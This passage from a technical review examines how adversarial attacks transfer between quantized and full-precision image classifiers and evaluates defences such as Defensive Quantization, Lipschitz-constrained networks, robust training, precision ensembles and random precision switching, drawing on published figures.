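To measure flatness, Yang and colleagues searched for the lowest loss near the attacked image, allowing each input number to change by at most 0.0005. They then calculated

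sharpness = 100 × (L − L_min) / (1 + L_min)

where L is the loss at the attacked image and L_min is the lowest loss found nearby. Lower values mean a flatter region.

| Source | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit network | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary two-bit network | 25.6 | 42.7 |
| QAA | 27.5 | 25.6 |

If an attack had raised the loss to 5, a sharpness of 71.8 would mean that the loss could fall to about 2.5 nearby, compared with only about 3.8 for a sharpness of 25.6.

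This fits the finding that two-bit networks tend to be better sources than 32-bit ones when the architectures differ. Flatness doesn't explain QAA's further advantage on ResNet-34, because the ordinary two-bit network was about as flat but its attacks succeeded 13.7 points less often. The measurement may exaggerate how flat rounded networks are. A change of 0.0005 may cross few rounding thresholds, and the search for the lowest loss relied on gradients, which are only approximate when activations are rounded.

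An attacker can find flat regions without quantization. LGV, an earlier method, trains a full-precision network for ten more passes over the data, saves 40 versions along the way and uses a different one at each step of the attack. Yang and colleagues found that LGV succeeded 94.0% of the time against the seven classifiers when combined with their strongest attack, compared with 93.5% for QAA. QAA needed a tenth of the training and a fortieth of the storage. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines flatness with variety among the source models. Its method succeeded 79.3% of the time against GoogLeNet, another image classifier, compared with 9.4% for an older attack that also seeks flat regions. QAA may gain variety by alternating its activations.

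### Rounding the inputs

Yang and colleagues' two-bit networks were better sources than targets when paired with their own 32-bit versions. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, found a similar asymmetry in networks that round the image before processing it, which is called input quantization. The weights and activations in these networks can still have 32 bits. The rounding rule is

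Q(x) = x_min + w × (floor((x − x_min) / w) + 1/2), where w = (x_max − x_min) / 2^n

Here n is the number of bits, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest input values in the batch. The rule divides the range into 2^n equal intervals and replaces each value with the middle of its interval. With two bits and a range from 0 to 1, the only possible values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

Ravikumar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their main network was ResNet18, and their main attack took 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used 1,000 images that all the models in a comparison had classified correctly, and counted an attack as transferred only if it fooled both the source and target models.

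Networks with more than two bits per input value were the best sources of attacks on average across targets. Attacks transferred much more easily from a network with two-bit inputs to the others than in the reverse direction. This asymmetry was weaker for networks with four-bit inputs. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore recommend one-bit or two-bit inputs for a defender's network.

The rounding rule may explain why networks with two-bit inputs are hard targets. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attack moves each by 0.031. With two-bit inputs, each interval is 0.25 wide, so only about one value in eight crosses a boundary. Those changes grow to 0.25, and the rest disappear. The network therefore receives scattered large changes that an attacker working on another model did not plan for. With four-bit inputs, about half the values cross a boundary, and with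 eight-bit inputs all of them do. A target with unrounded inputs receives every change at its original size, so it lacks this protection.

Rounding inputs to one or two bits also discards information that the network needs. ResNet18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.3% with unrounded inputs to 88.2% with two-bit inputs and 78.3% with one-bit inputs.

A released copy usually has rounded weights and sometimes rounded activations. Ravikumar and colleagues tested these separately, at bit-widths from 16 down to one. The best sources and the hardest targets changed with the dataset and the architecture, so the researchers made no general recommendation. Their results on input rounding do not show what happens with rounded weights.

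Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other between full-precision models. Attacks from VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than attacks from ResNets fooled VGG networks. When attacks transfer better from a low-precision network than to it, the cause may therefore be a difference other than precision.

*TREND* also includes the comparison that was missing in 2019, between separately trained full-precision networks with the same architecture. In one test on CIFAR-10, 1,000 attacks on one ResNet18 fooled three others, trained from different random starting weights, 509, 534 and 566 times. For VGG11, the figures were between 709 and 760. In a larger test with ten ResNet18s, an average of 8,166 attacked images transferred, which is at least about 82% because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images.

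The 2019 figure of 64% for many-step attacks from the network with four-bit weights and activations is within the range that Ravikumar and colleagues found without rounding. The networks and scoring rules differ, but the result supports the view that separate training, rather than rounding, limited transfer in 2019.

Ravikumar and colleagues also found that the best source can change with the budget. They modelled the number of images that transfer at budget ε as

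f(ε) = a × (1 − e^(−kε))

where a is the number the curve levels off at and k controls how quickly it gets there. For example, a source with a = 900 and k = 60 would fool 406 images at a budget of 0.01, compared with 259 for a source with a = 1,000 and k = 30. At a budget of 0.1, the second source would lead by 950 to 898. Yang and colleagues used only one budget on ImageNet, so their two-bit networks might not have the same advantage with smaller changes.

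Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, also report that attacks transferred better from eight-bit networks to the originals than the reverse. The evidence is weak because they used only rotations, shifts and two kinds of random noise, as their software could not compute gradients through the eight-bit networks. In their results, the eight-bit networks were more vulnerable than the originals, which contradicts their suggestion that the eight-bit networks produced stronger attacks because they were more robust.

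### Attacks built by querying an eight-bit device

The attackers in these experiments could run the source model and inspect its weights. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who has only a small device running an eight-bit network. The attacker can feed images to the device and see the predicted class, but cannot see the network's weights or confidence scores.

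For CIFAR-10, Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 training images to the target and used its answers to train an unrounded substitute, which agreed with the target on about 83% of images. They then built attacks on the substitute with a budget of 8/255 and tried them on 1,000 test images. They repeated the experiment with a network that detects whether a picture contains a person.

Huckelberry and colleagues report that the attacks transferred equally well to the eight-bit and full-precision models. But they also write that the attack's effectiveness "diminishes on full-precision models", and conclude that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The accuracy losses they report, in percentage points, show how they reached both statements.

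| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Person detector, 8-bit | Person detector, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, many steps | 47.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Substitute, one step | 35.3 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Square Attack, with a limit per pixel | 5.2 | 82.2 | 5.0 | 53.7 |

ZOO and Square Attack query the target directly and use its confidence scores. They did little damage to the eight-bit CIFAR-10 network but a great deal to the 32-bit one. The many-step attack from the substitute had nearly the same effect on both, 47.3 points at eight bits and 44.6 at 32, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. It therefore did far more damage than ZOO and Square Attack at eight bits but much less at 32. Against the person detector, the many-step attack did slightly more damage at 32 bits than at eight.

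The effect is smaller only in comparison with the rival attacks. The similar losses at both precisions suggest that the substitute's attacks exploit weaknesses shared by the eight-bit and 32-bit networks, rather than ones specific to the hardware. Shared weaknesses are worse for a company that serves the high-precision version.

The figures for ZOO and Square Attack come from *David and Goliath* (2024), which tested attacks on the same kinds of network. That study also tried attacks built on 32-bit networks against 16-bit and eight-bit versions, and found that transfer depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. Huckelberry and colleagues present their result as contradicting this one, but they built their attacks on larger networks trained to imitate the target's answers, whereas *David and Goliath* used the 32-bit version of the target.

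*Breaking TinyML* is only indirect evidence that an attacker could use an eight-bit device to fool a 32-bit service. The substitutes were not quantized, and the paper lists separate substitutes for the eight-bit and 32-bit targets, so the attacks on the 32-bit networks may have come from substitutes trained on the 32-bit networks' outputs. Still, the substitutes agreed with their targets about equally often at both precisions, and the two versions of the CIFAR-10 network had almost the same accuracy. Attacks made with a substitute trained on the eight-bit network's outputs would therefore probably have fooled the 32-bit network too.

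### Keeping the copy's weights secret

A company might put its low-precision model inside a locked device instead of releasing the weights, but an attacker who owns the device can still query the model without the company knowing. On the three small processors that Huckelberry and colleagues tested, the 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 took between half an hour and 3.4 hours.

The ImageNet results suggest that withholding the low-precision copy from attackers may sometimes do little to protect the high-precision model. Attacks made on the two-bit ResNet-34 worked as well against the 32-bit ResNet-18 as attacks made on ResNet-18's own two-bit version. But all these networks learned from the same public images, which gives them shared weaknesses. An attacker may find it much harder to train a useful substitute for a model whose training data are private.

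Huckelberry and colleagues' attacker had that advantage too, because the 50,000 images came from the target's training data. Even so, the attacks on the person detector lowered its accuracy by at most 12.7 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with two possible answers is harder to fool, and that its answers give less information to someone training a substitute. For such a task, withholding the weights may still protect the served model if an attack built with the weights would do much more damage, but *Breaking TinyML* includes no such attack for comparison.

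## Defensive Quantization: limiting how far a network amplifies small changes

If others already have a low-precision copy of a company's model, the company can still try to make the model it serves less sensitive to any kind of small change to its input. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) proposes a training method that limits how much each layer can amplify a change to its input. The method was meant to protect the quantized network, but the limit acts on the weights and doesn't depend on rounding, so a company could also apply it at full precision.

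### How a small change outgrows the rounding step

Rounding the input image can weaken some attacks, but rounding the activations inside the network does not. Lin and colleagues attribute this to error amplification, in which successive layers enlarge a small change until it is bigger than the rounding step.

Suppose each layer multiplies a change by 1.2. After 20 layers, a change of 0.01 has grown to

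0.01 × 1.2^20 ≈ 0.38

Four-bit activations between 0 and 1 have 16 possible values, 0.067 apart. If activations are spread evenly, a change of 0.01 alters the rounded value of only about one in seven, and rounding removes the change from the rest. A change of 0.38 moves an activation five or six steps. Real quantized networks round after every layer, so a small change that pushes an activation across a rounding threshold in an early layer becomes a full step of 0.067, which later layers then enlarge.

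Lin and colleagues checked this with 128 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the gap between a network's activations on clean and attacked images after the first layer, with and without three-bit rounding. Rounding narrowed the gap when the attack changed each pixel by up to about 3/255, and widened it when the change was larger. In VGG-16, the gap grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits.

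### A penalty on amplification

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the most that f can stretch any change. For layers in sequence, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so 20 layers with a constant of 1.2 could enlarge a change 38 times, and 20 layers with a constant of 1 could not enlarge it at all.

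When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along different perpendicular directions.) Computing them for every matrix throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss instead:

total loss = classification loss + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

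The sum runs over all the weight matrices, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, each matrix's penalty is the sum of (σ² − 1)² over its singular values σ. A singular value of 1.2 adds 0.19 to this sum, one of 0.8 adds 0.13, and one of 1 adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes each matrix towards being orthogonal, meaning that it rotates its input without stretching or shrinking it.

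At each training step, the network rounds its activations on the forward pass, the straight-through estimator carries the gradients back through the rounding, and the regularization penalty adds its own gradient for the weights. Lin and colleagues did not round the weights. In residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, they replaced the sum with a weighted average, because adding two paths that each preserve a change can double it.

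The penalty discourages amplification but doesn't rule it out. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many overlapping patches of an image, but the penalty is based on only one patch at a time. A 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3 has a singular value of 1, so its penalty is zero, yet raising every pixel by 0.01 raises its output by 0.03. The penalty also doesn't account for batch normalisation, a step in each block that rescales the activations.

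A network with rounded activations also has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the rounding thresholds. The Lipschitz analysis therefore fits a full-precision served model better than the quantized networks Lin and colleagues intended it for.

### Direct attacks

Lin and colleagues first attacked each network with its own gradients, using the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The regularized networks used β = 0.001.

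| Activations | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Regularized, clean | Regularized, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5-bit | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4-bit | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3-bit | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2-bit | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1-bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Rounding the activations to five bits lowered the ordinary network's robust accuracy by nine points and barely reduced its clean accuracy. VGG-16 lost 25 points of robust accuracy. With the regularizer, the quantized networks did slightly better than the full-precision one.

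Most of the improvement came from the regularizer rather than quantization. The regularizer raised the full-precision network's robust accuracy by 9.8 points, and the best quantized network scored only 2.7 points higher than that. A served model could therefore get most of the benefit without quantization. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

A stronger, many-step attack removes nearly all of this benefit. With β = 0.002 and one-bit activations, the regularized network kept 4% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 1% for the ordinary full-precision network. At 16/255, both scored zero. Lin and colleagues report no many-step result for the regularized network at full precision.

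### Attacks transferred from a separate network

To imitate an attacker who has no access to the target, Lin and colleagues trained a separate VGG-16 on the same data and used it to generate the attacks. The target was a Wide ResNet, which had one-bit activations in every result that includes Defensive Quantization. The table shows the target's accuracy on many-step attacks at three budgets.

| Training of the target | CIFAR-10: 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | SVHN: 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
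|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 64% | 42% | 92% | 58% | 30% |
| Defensive Quantization | 87% | 50% | 27% | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 91% | 89% | 94% | 83% | 72% |
| Both | 94% | 92% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 84% |

On CIFAR-10, Defensive Quantization on its own made the target easier to fool, lowering accuracy at 8/255 from 64% to 50%, although Lin and colleagues write that it "consistently improves the black-box robustness". On SVHN, it raised accuracy by at most two points. The method helped clearly only when they combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Even then, most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from adversarial training, which raised accuracy at 8/255 from 64% to 91% before Defensive Quantization added one more point.

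These attacks were transferred from an ordinary network to a quantized network with a different architecture. An attacker who holds a released copy would instead transfer attacks from a quantized network to a full-precision one with the same architecture. The ordinary target also lacks both the regularizer and one-bit activations, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the 14-point loss.

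### What the regularizer might do for a served model

For the full-precision network trained with the regularizer, Lin and colleagues report robust accuracy only against the direct one-step attack. They did not test it against attacks built on its low-bit versions. Whether the regularizer would stop such attacks depends on two opposing effects.

In the estimate based on Demontis and colleagues, the damage from a transferred attack is proportional to the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the target's and source's gradients. Limiting amplification should shorten the target's gradient, which weakens every attack, including one built on a faithful copy of the target. The limit on transfer in *TRS* also tightens when the gradients are shorter.

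But the regularizer probably also makes the copy more faithful. If rounding adds an error r at each layer and each layer multiplies the error it receives by 1.2, the total after 20 layers can reach about 187r. If the layers don't amplify the error, the total can't exceed 20r. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applies similar reasoning to rounded weights and measures the damage by the largest singular value of a layer's rounding error. In the first table, one-bit rounding lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 94.8% to 42.0% but left the regularized network's almost unchanged, which fits this account. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) also treats rounding as a perturbation similar to an attack, and notes that Lin and colleagues had some success in making post-training quantization more accurate, though on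 limited evidence.

A copy whose outputs stay closer to the original's may also have gradients that align better with the original's. Suppose the regularizer shortens the served model's gradient by a third but raises its cosine with the copy's gradient from 0.5 to 0.9. A direct attack then does a third less damage, but a transferred attack does about 20% more, because its damage depends on the gradient's length times the cosine, which rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 (0.67 × 0.9).

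Regularization might also make the copy a better source of attacks that transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a penalty on how fast their outputs change as the input changes, similar in purpose to Lin and colleagues' penalty. With perturbations of up to 8/255, attacks built on these networks fooled a ResNet50 94.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for attacks built on an ordinary network. The sources were not quantized and the targets had ordinary training, so the result is a concern mainly for a company that regularizes the copy but not the served model.

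To settle the matter, researchers would need two served models, one with the regularizer and one without, and a rounded copy of each. They would craft attacks on each copy, run them on its original, and compare the damage to the two originals.

### Limits that come with a guarantee

If a company knows its served model's Lipschitz constant, it can guarantee some answers against any attacker, however good the copy. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that a classifier's answer cannot change unless the input moves by more than

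(winning score − next highest score) / (√2 × L)

where L is the constant and the movement is measured by its length. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. With L = 1, the winning score must lead by 2.46 to guarantee the answer against such a change, and with L = 10 it must lead by 24.6. The guarantee says only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer stays wrong.

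Lin and colleagues offered no guarantee of this kind. In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants gives such a large L that the formula guarantees almost no protection, so later researchers built networks whose matrices stay orthogonal by construction. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) adjust each matrix while keeping it almost exactly orthogonal, then reset all its singular values to 1 once per pass through the data to clear accumulated errors. They trained networks of one to two billion parameters this way, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the share of images their networks classified correctly with a guarantee against changes of length 1 was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this type.

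A length of 1 is small for an ImageNet picture. The attacks that Yang and colleagues transferred from two-bit networks could be up to 32.5 long, so a guarantee that holds up to length 1 would not cover them.

### Robust training before, during or after quantization

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments it gave much better results than the regularizer alone. Its effect on a served model depends on when the company does the training.

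In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) attribute conflicting findings on whether fewer bits make a network more robust to differences in whether, and at what stage, the studies used robust training. Attack strength also mattered. Without robust training, fewer bits helped against weak attacks. At an attack strength of 1/255, reducing the activations to two bits raised robust accuracy by 33.47 points, compared with 7.31 points for the weights. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that rounding removes changes of up to about 3/255. At 8/255, every network without robust training had a robust accuracy close to zero.

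Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one directly at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The quantized networks have rounded weights and activations, and the 32-bit column gives results for networks trained the same way without rounding.

| When robust training took place | 4-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never; rounded after training | 87.9% / 0.0% | 92.0% / 0.0% | 92.2% / 0.0% |
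| Before rounding | 76.2% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 77.1% / 46.4% |
| Before, then ordinary quantization-aware training | 89.0% / 0.1% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 90.9% / 0.0% |
| During quantization-aware training, from random weights | 72.2% / 45.8% | 74.4% / 46.8% | 76.3% / 46.8% |
| During, from ordinary trained weights | 65.0% / 50.3% | 67.2% / 36.9% | 70.7% / 41.3% |
| Before and during | 76.2% / 48.5% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 77.5% / 46.3% |

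Rounding a robust network preserved its robustness. Li and colleagues write that robust accuracy fell with fewer bits, but the accuracy they report rises from 46.4% at 32 bits to 47.8% at four, a difference too small to mean much. Retraining the robust network on clean images eliminated its robustness at every bit-width.

Robust training can also come after quantization. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, rounded an ordinary ResNet-18 to eight bits and then trained it briefly on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 60.03%, slightly above the 58.08% of a network trained robustly before rounding. In larger tests with a stronger set of attacks, a Wide ResNet trained this way reached only 20.77%, similar to the 19.99% from full robust training without rounding. The brief training took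 about 10 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 118 minutes for full robust training.

Making only the released copy robust takes little compute and may appeal to someone who cares only about that copy, but it doesn't protect the model the company serves. If that model was trained in the ordinary way, its robust accuracy stays near zero. Of the three methods, only robust training before quantization changes the served model.

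Making only the copy robust could help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on mildly attacked images were often better sources of transferable attacks than ordinary networks. At 8/255, attacks from such a source fooled a ResNet50 87.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for attacks from the ordinary source. Training on stronger attacks eventually reversed the effect, because the source's gradients became less similar to the target's.

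If the company rounds a robust served model without other changes, the copy is robust too, and both are harder to fool. But the attacker can then develop attacks on a copy that closely resembles the target. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, the full-precision network with adversarial training kept 91% accuracy at 8/255 against attacks from the separate VGG-16, but only 43% against attacks that used its own gradients. Attacks from a rounded copy could leave accuracy anywhere between those figures. The studies by Li and colleagues and by Thorsteinsson and colleagues attacked each network directly and did not test transfer between bit-widths.

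Retraining the copy on clean images would make it a less faithful stand-in for a robust served model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this retraining also raised the four-bit network's clean accuracy from 76% to 89%. Users would get a more accurate copy that is very easy to fool. The attacks that fool it might transfer poorly, as those from the VGG-16 did, but a copy that started from the served model's weights resembles that model more than a separate VGG-16 does.

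### Later work on robust quantization-aware training

More recent methods have also focused on the quantized network. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) compared robust training during quantization with robust training before it. At a budget of 0.03, the network trained robustly during quantization had 68.6% accuracy, and the one quantized after robust training had 62.85%. The robust full-precision network had 74.53%, less than four points below its clean accuracy. The robust network in Li and colleagues' experiment lost about 31 points at nearly the same budget, which suggests that Guesmi and colleagues used a weak attack.

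They also report 52.64% robust accuracy from quantization-aware training without any attacked images, which is harder to believe because Li and colleagues measured almost zero for such networks. Gradient masking could explain the difference. Huckelberry and colleagues argue more generally that quantized networks can seem robust because the usual attacks are poorly suited to them.

Guesmi and colleagues mainly studied adversarial patches, which alter a small area of the image heavily instead of changing every pixel slightly. They measured transfer from high precision to low, and patches made on 32-bit networks still fooled two-bit networks more than 70% of the time in most of their CIFAR-10 tests. Their defence trains the network on patches made under simulated rounding, varies the bit-width during training and adds random disturbances to the gradients. It cut the patches' success by up to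 25% compared with earlier defences.

*DivQAT* (2025) changes quantization-aware training for a different purpose, to stop outsiders from reconstructing a quantized model by querying it. This could hinder an attacker who has only a locked device and must train a substitute from its outputs, but not one who already has the quantized model's weights.

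## Voting among precisions and switching between them at random

Two kinds of defence try to exploit the differences between bit-widths. One runs each input through several versions of a network at different precisions and takes a vote among their outputs. The other keeps a single network and rounds it to a randomly chosen precision each time it answers. Both assume that an attack designed for one version will often fail on the others, so both are weaker when the attacker accounts for all the versions.

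### Answering only when the versions agree

After finding in 2019 that attacks transferred weakly between bit-widths, Bernhard and colleagues combined five of their networks into a filter. They used the 32-bit network and four networks with one, two, three and four bits for both weights and activations. The filter outputs a class only if at least m of the five networks predict it, and otherwise rejects the input. They set m to four for CIFAR-10 and five for SVHN.

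The filter gave an answer for 87% of clean images on each dataset. Of those answers, 90% were correct on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. Across all clean images, including those the filter refused, users would get a correct answer for about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on SVHN, compared with 89% and 96% from the 32-bit network alone.

Bernhard and colleagues reported a "defense accuracy", the share of attacked images that the filter either refused or classified correctly. Each cell of the table gives two CIFAR-10 figures, the accuracy of the 32-bit network alone and then the filter's defense accuracy.

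| Network used to craft the attack | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7% / 44% | 3% / 60% | 0% / 41% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 32% / 48% | 36% / 64% | 33% / 42% |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 38% / 44% | 25% / 42% | 42% / 57% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 30% / 38% | 29% / 53% | 57% / 54% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 88% / 88% | 77% / 84% | 81% / 82% |

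The filter helped most against attacks made on the 32-bit network, the case it was designed for. Against attacks made on networks with two to four bits, it gained 13 points on average, ranging from a loss of three points to a gain of 28. It was much more effective on SVHN, where the corresponding figures were between 75% and 83%, because all five networks had to agree before it gave an output.

These figures overstate how well the filter works because they count a refusal as a success. When the source had two to four bits, the filter still answered between 36% and 62% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the reported rates imply that almost all of those answers were wrong. The voting rule partly explains this. An attack that fools the copy removes one correct vote, so on CIFAR-10 the other four networks must all be right for the filter to give the correct answer. On SVHN a correct answer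 becomes impossible, so the filter can only refuse or answer wrongly.

Bernhard and colleagues built each attack on one network without trying to fool the other four, but a third of the one-step attacks that fooled the four-bit CIFAR-10 network also fooled all the others. The researchers acknowledge that the filter is "useless with an attacker aware of the implementation details" and suggest using it only alongside other defences.

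### EMPIR

A smaller ensemble takes less compute to run. In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) trained one full-precision network and two low-precision ones from different random starting weights, then took the majority vote of the three. The full-precision network was meant to keep accuracy high on clean images, and the low-precision networks were meant to resist attacks.

For CIFAR-10, one low-precision network had four-bit weights and the other had two-bit weights. Sen and colleagues estimate storage by adding up the bits per weight relative to a 32-bit network, which gives

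1 + 4/32 + 2/32 ≈ 1.19

or 19% more than the full-precision network alone. By the same formula, the five networks in the 2019 filter would need 31% more. The extra computing time also stays below 25% for EMPIR, but only on chips that run faster at low precision.

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent is the basic iterative method started from a random point near the image.

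| Images | One full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Basic iterative | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.7% | 13.6% |

EMPIR gained 15 points on average but only three against projected gradient descent. That attack differs from the basic iterative method mainly in its starting point, and here both used the same budget (0.1), step size and number of steps. Changing the starting point should not lower EMPIR's accuracy by 11 points unless the basic iterative method was getting stuck.

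*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) soon confirmed the weakness with a simple attack that averages the three networks' class probabilities and treats the result as a single model. The attack cut EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and a perturbation budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. Sen and colleagues had averaged gradients only from the networks that voted for the winning class, and had stopped after 40 steps.

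The new attack was not well matched to the voting rule, because it was designed to mislead all three networks when misleading two would have been enough. An attack made for EMPIR needs access to all three networks or close substitutes for them, and neither paper tested an attack built on a single released copy.

Sen and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from low precision. On handwritten digits, one full-precision network kept 14.3% accuracy against the one-step attack, three full-precision networks voting together kept 31%, and three low-precision networks voting together kept 56.9%. Low precision therefore added more than voting alone, at least against a weak attack, though some of that gain may come from gradient masking.

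### Choosing voters that share few weaknesses

Ravikumar and colleagues measured how often attacks transferred between each pair of candidate networks, averaged the rates for the two directions, and built groups from the networks with the lowest averages. Each group takes a majority vote, and if there is no majority, it uses the answer of one member chosen at random.

Their best group of three on CIFAR-10 had one ordinary ResNet18 and two that rounded the input image to one bit and two bits. Against attacks with a budget of 0.01, the group's robust accuracy was 8.43 times that of the ordinary network but only 1.30 times that of the network with one-bit inputs, so most of the protection came from rounding the image. The ordinary network mainly restored accuracy on clean images, which is only 78% with one-bit inputs.

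To test these groups, Ravikumar and colleagues developed a stronger attack that averages only the signs of the members' gradients. The usual method averages the gradients themselves, and they found that one member's large gradient can dominate the result. Suppose the three gradients for a pixel are 9, −1 and −1. Their average is about 2.3, so the attacker brightens the pixel, which helps against the first network and hurts against the other two. Averaging the signs gives −1/3, so the attacker darkens the pixel, which helps against two networks, enough to win a majority vote. Using signs made attacks up to 1.56 times as successful, with the biggest improvement at small budgets.

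The best group did not rely on rounded weights or activations. Ravikumar and colleagues had found no consistent pattern in how attacks transferred between networks that differed only in weight or activation precision, and adding a full-precision VGG11 trained with a different optimiser made the group stronger. Varying the inputs, architecture and training method may therefore be a better way to make voting models disagree about attacks than varying the precision of their weights.

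Such a group might protect a high-precision service whose low-precision copy is public. An attack made on the copy would probably fool the service's ordinary network, but attacks transfer poorly to networks with one-bit and two-bit inputs, so those networks could outvote the ordinary one. Ravikumar and colleagues attacked their groups using the gradients of every member, so they didn't test this case.

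### Training one network to run at many precisions

Running several networks on every input takes a lot of computation. Researchers at Rice University proposed instead running one network at a precision chosen at random. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that attacks transfer poorly between versions of an adversarially trained network that are rounded to different precisions without retraining. Its companion paper, *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), describes the method, Random Precision Switch, in detail and presents a chip designed to run it.

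Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a precision at random, by default from four to 16 bits, and round the weights and activations to it.
2. Attack a batch of training images in seven small steps, using the gradients of that rounded version.
3. Adjust the stored weights so that the same version classifies the attacked images correctly.

The network also keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for each precision, because rounding changes them. This keeps the network accurate at every precision. Fu and colleagues also wanted separate statistics for security, because they make the network's versions at different precisions differ more. The network switches to a randomly chosen precision for each input and applies the matching statistics.

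Fu and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between precisions by measuring a network's robust accuracy for every pairing of attack precision and answering precision. They first tested a ResNet-18 variant with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It was most vulnerable when the two precisions matched, and attacks transferred poorly between different precisions, even close ones. Average robust accuracy across the pairings was higher than at full precision, where it was 51.2% after training on seven-step attacks and 47.1% after training on one-step attacks, though the paper's main table lists the second figure as 41.76%. Training with random precisions and separate statistics widened the gap between matched and mismatched attacks, especially at higher precisions.

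Poor transfer is easier to explain between very coarse versions of a network than between high-precision ones. At 12 bits, rounding moves a value by at most about 1/8,000 of its range, and a change of 8/255 in a pixel is more than 250 times larger. Fu and colleagues suggest that the rounding noise separating two precisions protects the target, and that gradient-based attacks cannot learn this noise. Another possibility is that attacks on a robust network often only just succeed, so a tiny difference in the target can make them fail.

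### The gains from random switching

In the main tests, the attacker and the defender each chose a precision at random from the same set. If the set contains every whole number of bits from four to 16, the choices match one time in 13. Most of the results therefore measure attacks made at a different precision from the defender's.

The table shows the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 variant after training on seven-step attacks.

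| Attack | Full precision | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner with a limit of 8/255 per pixel | 57.9% | 71.4% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| AutoAttack, 12/255 | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Bandits, 8/255 | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| Bandits, 12/255 | 46.0% | 70.5% |

Accuracy on clean images was about 82% with or without switching. With the training method that takes less compute, switching raised robust accuracy from 41.8% to 59.3% but cut clean accuracy by four points. On ImageNet, a larger network gained about ten points against a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255 and four points on clean images.

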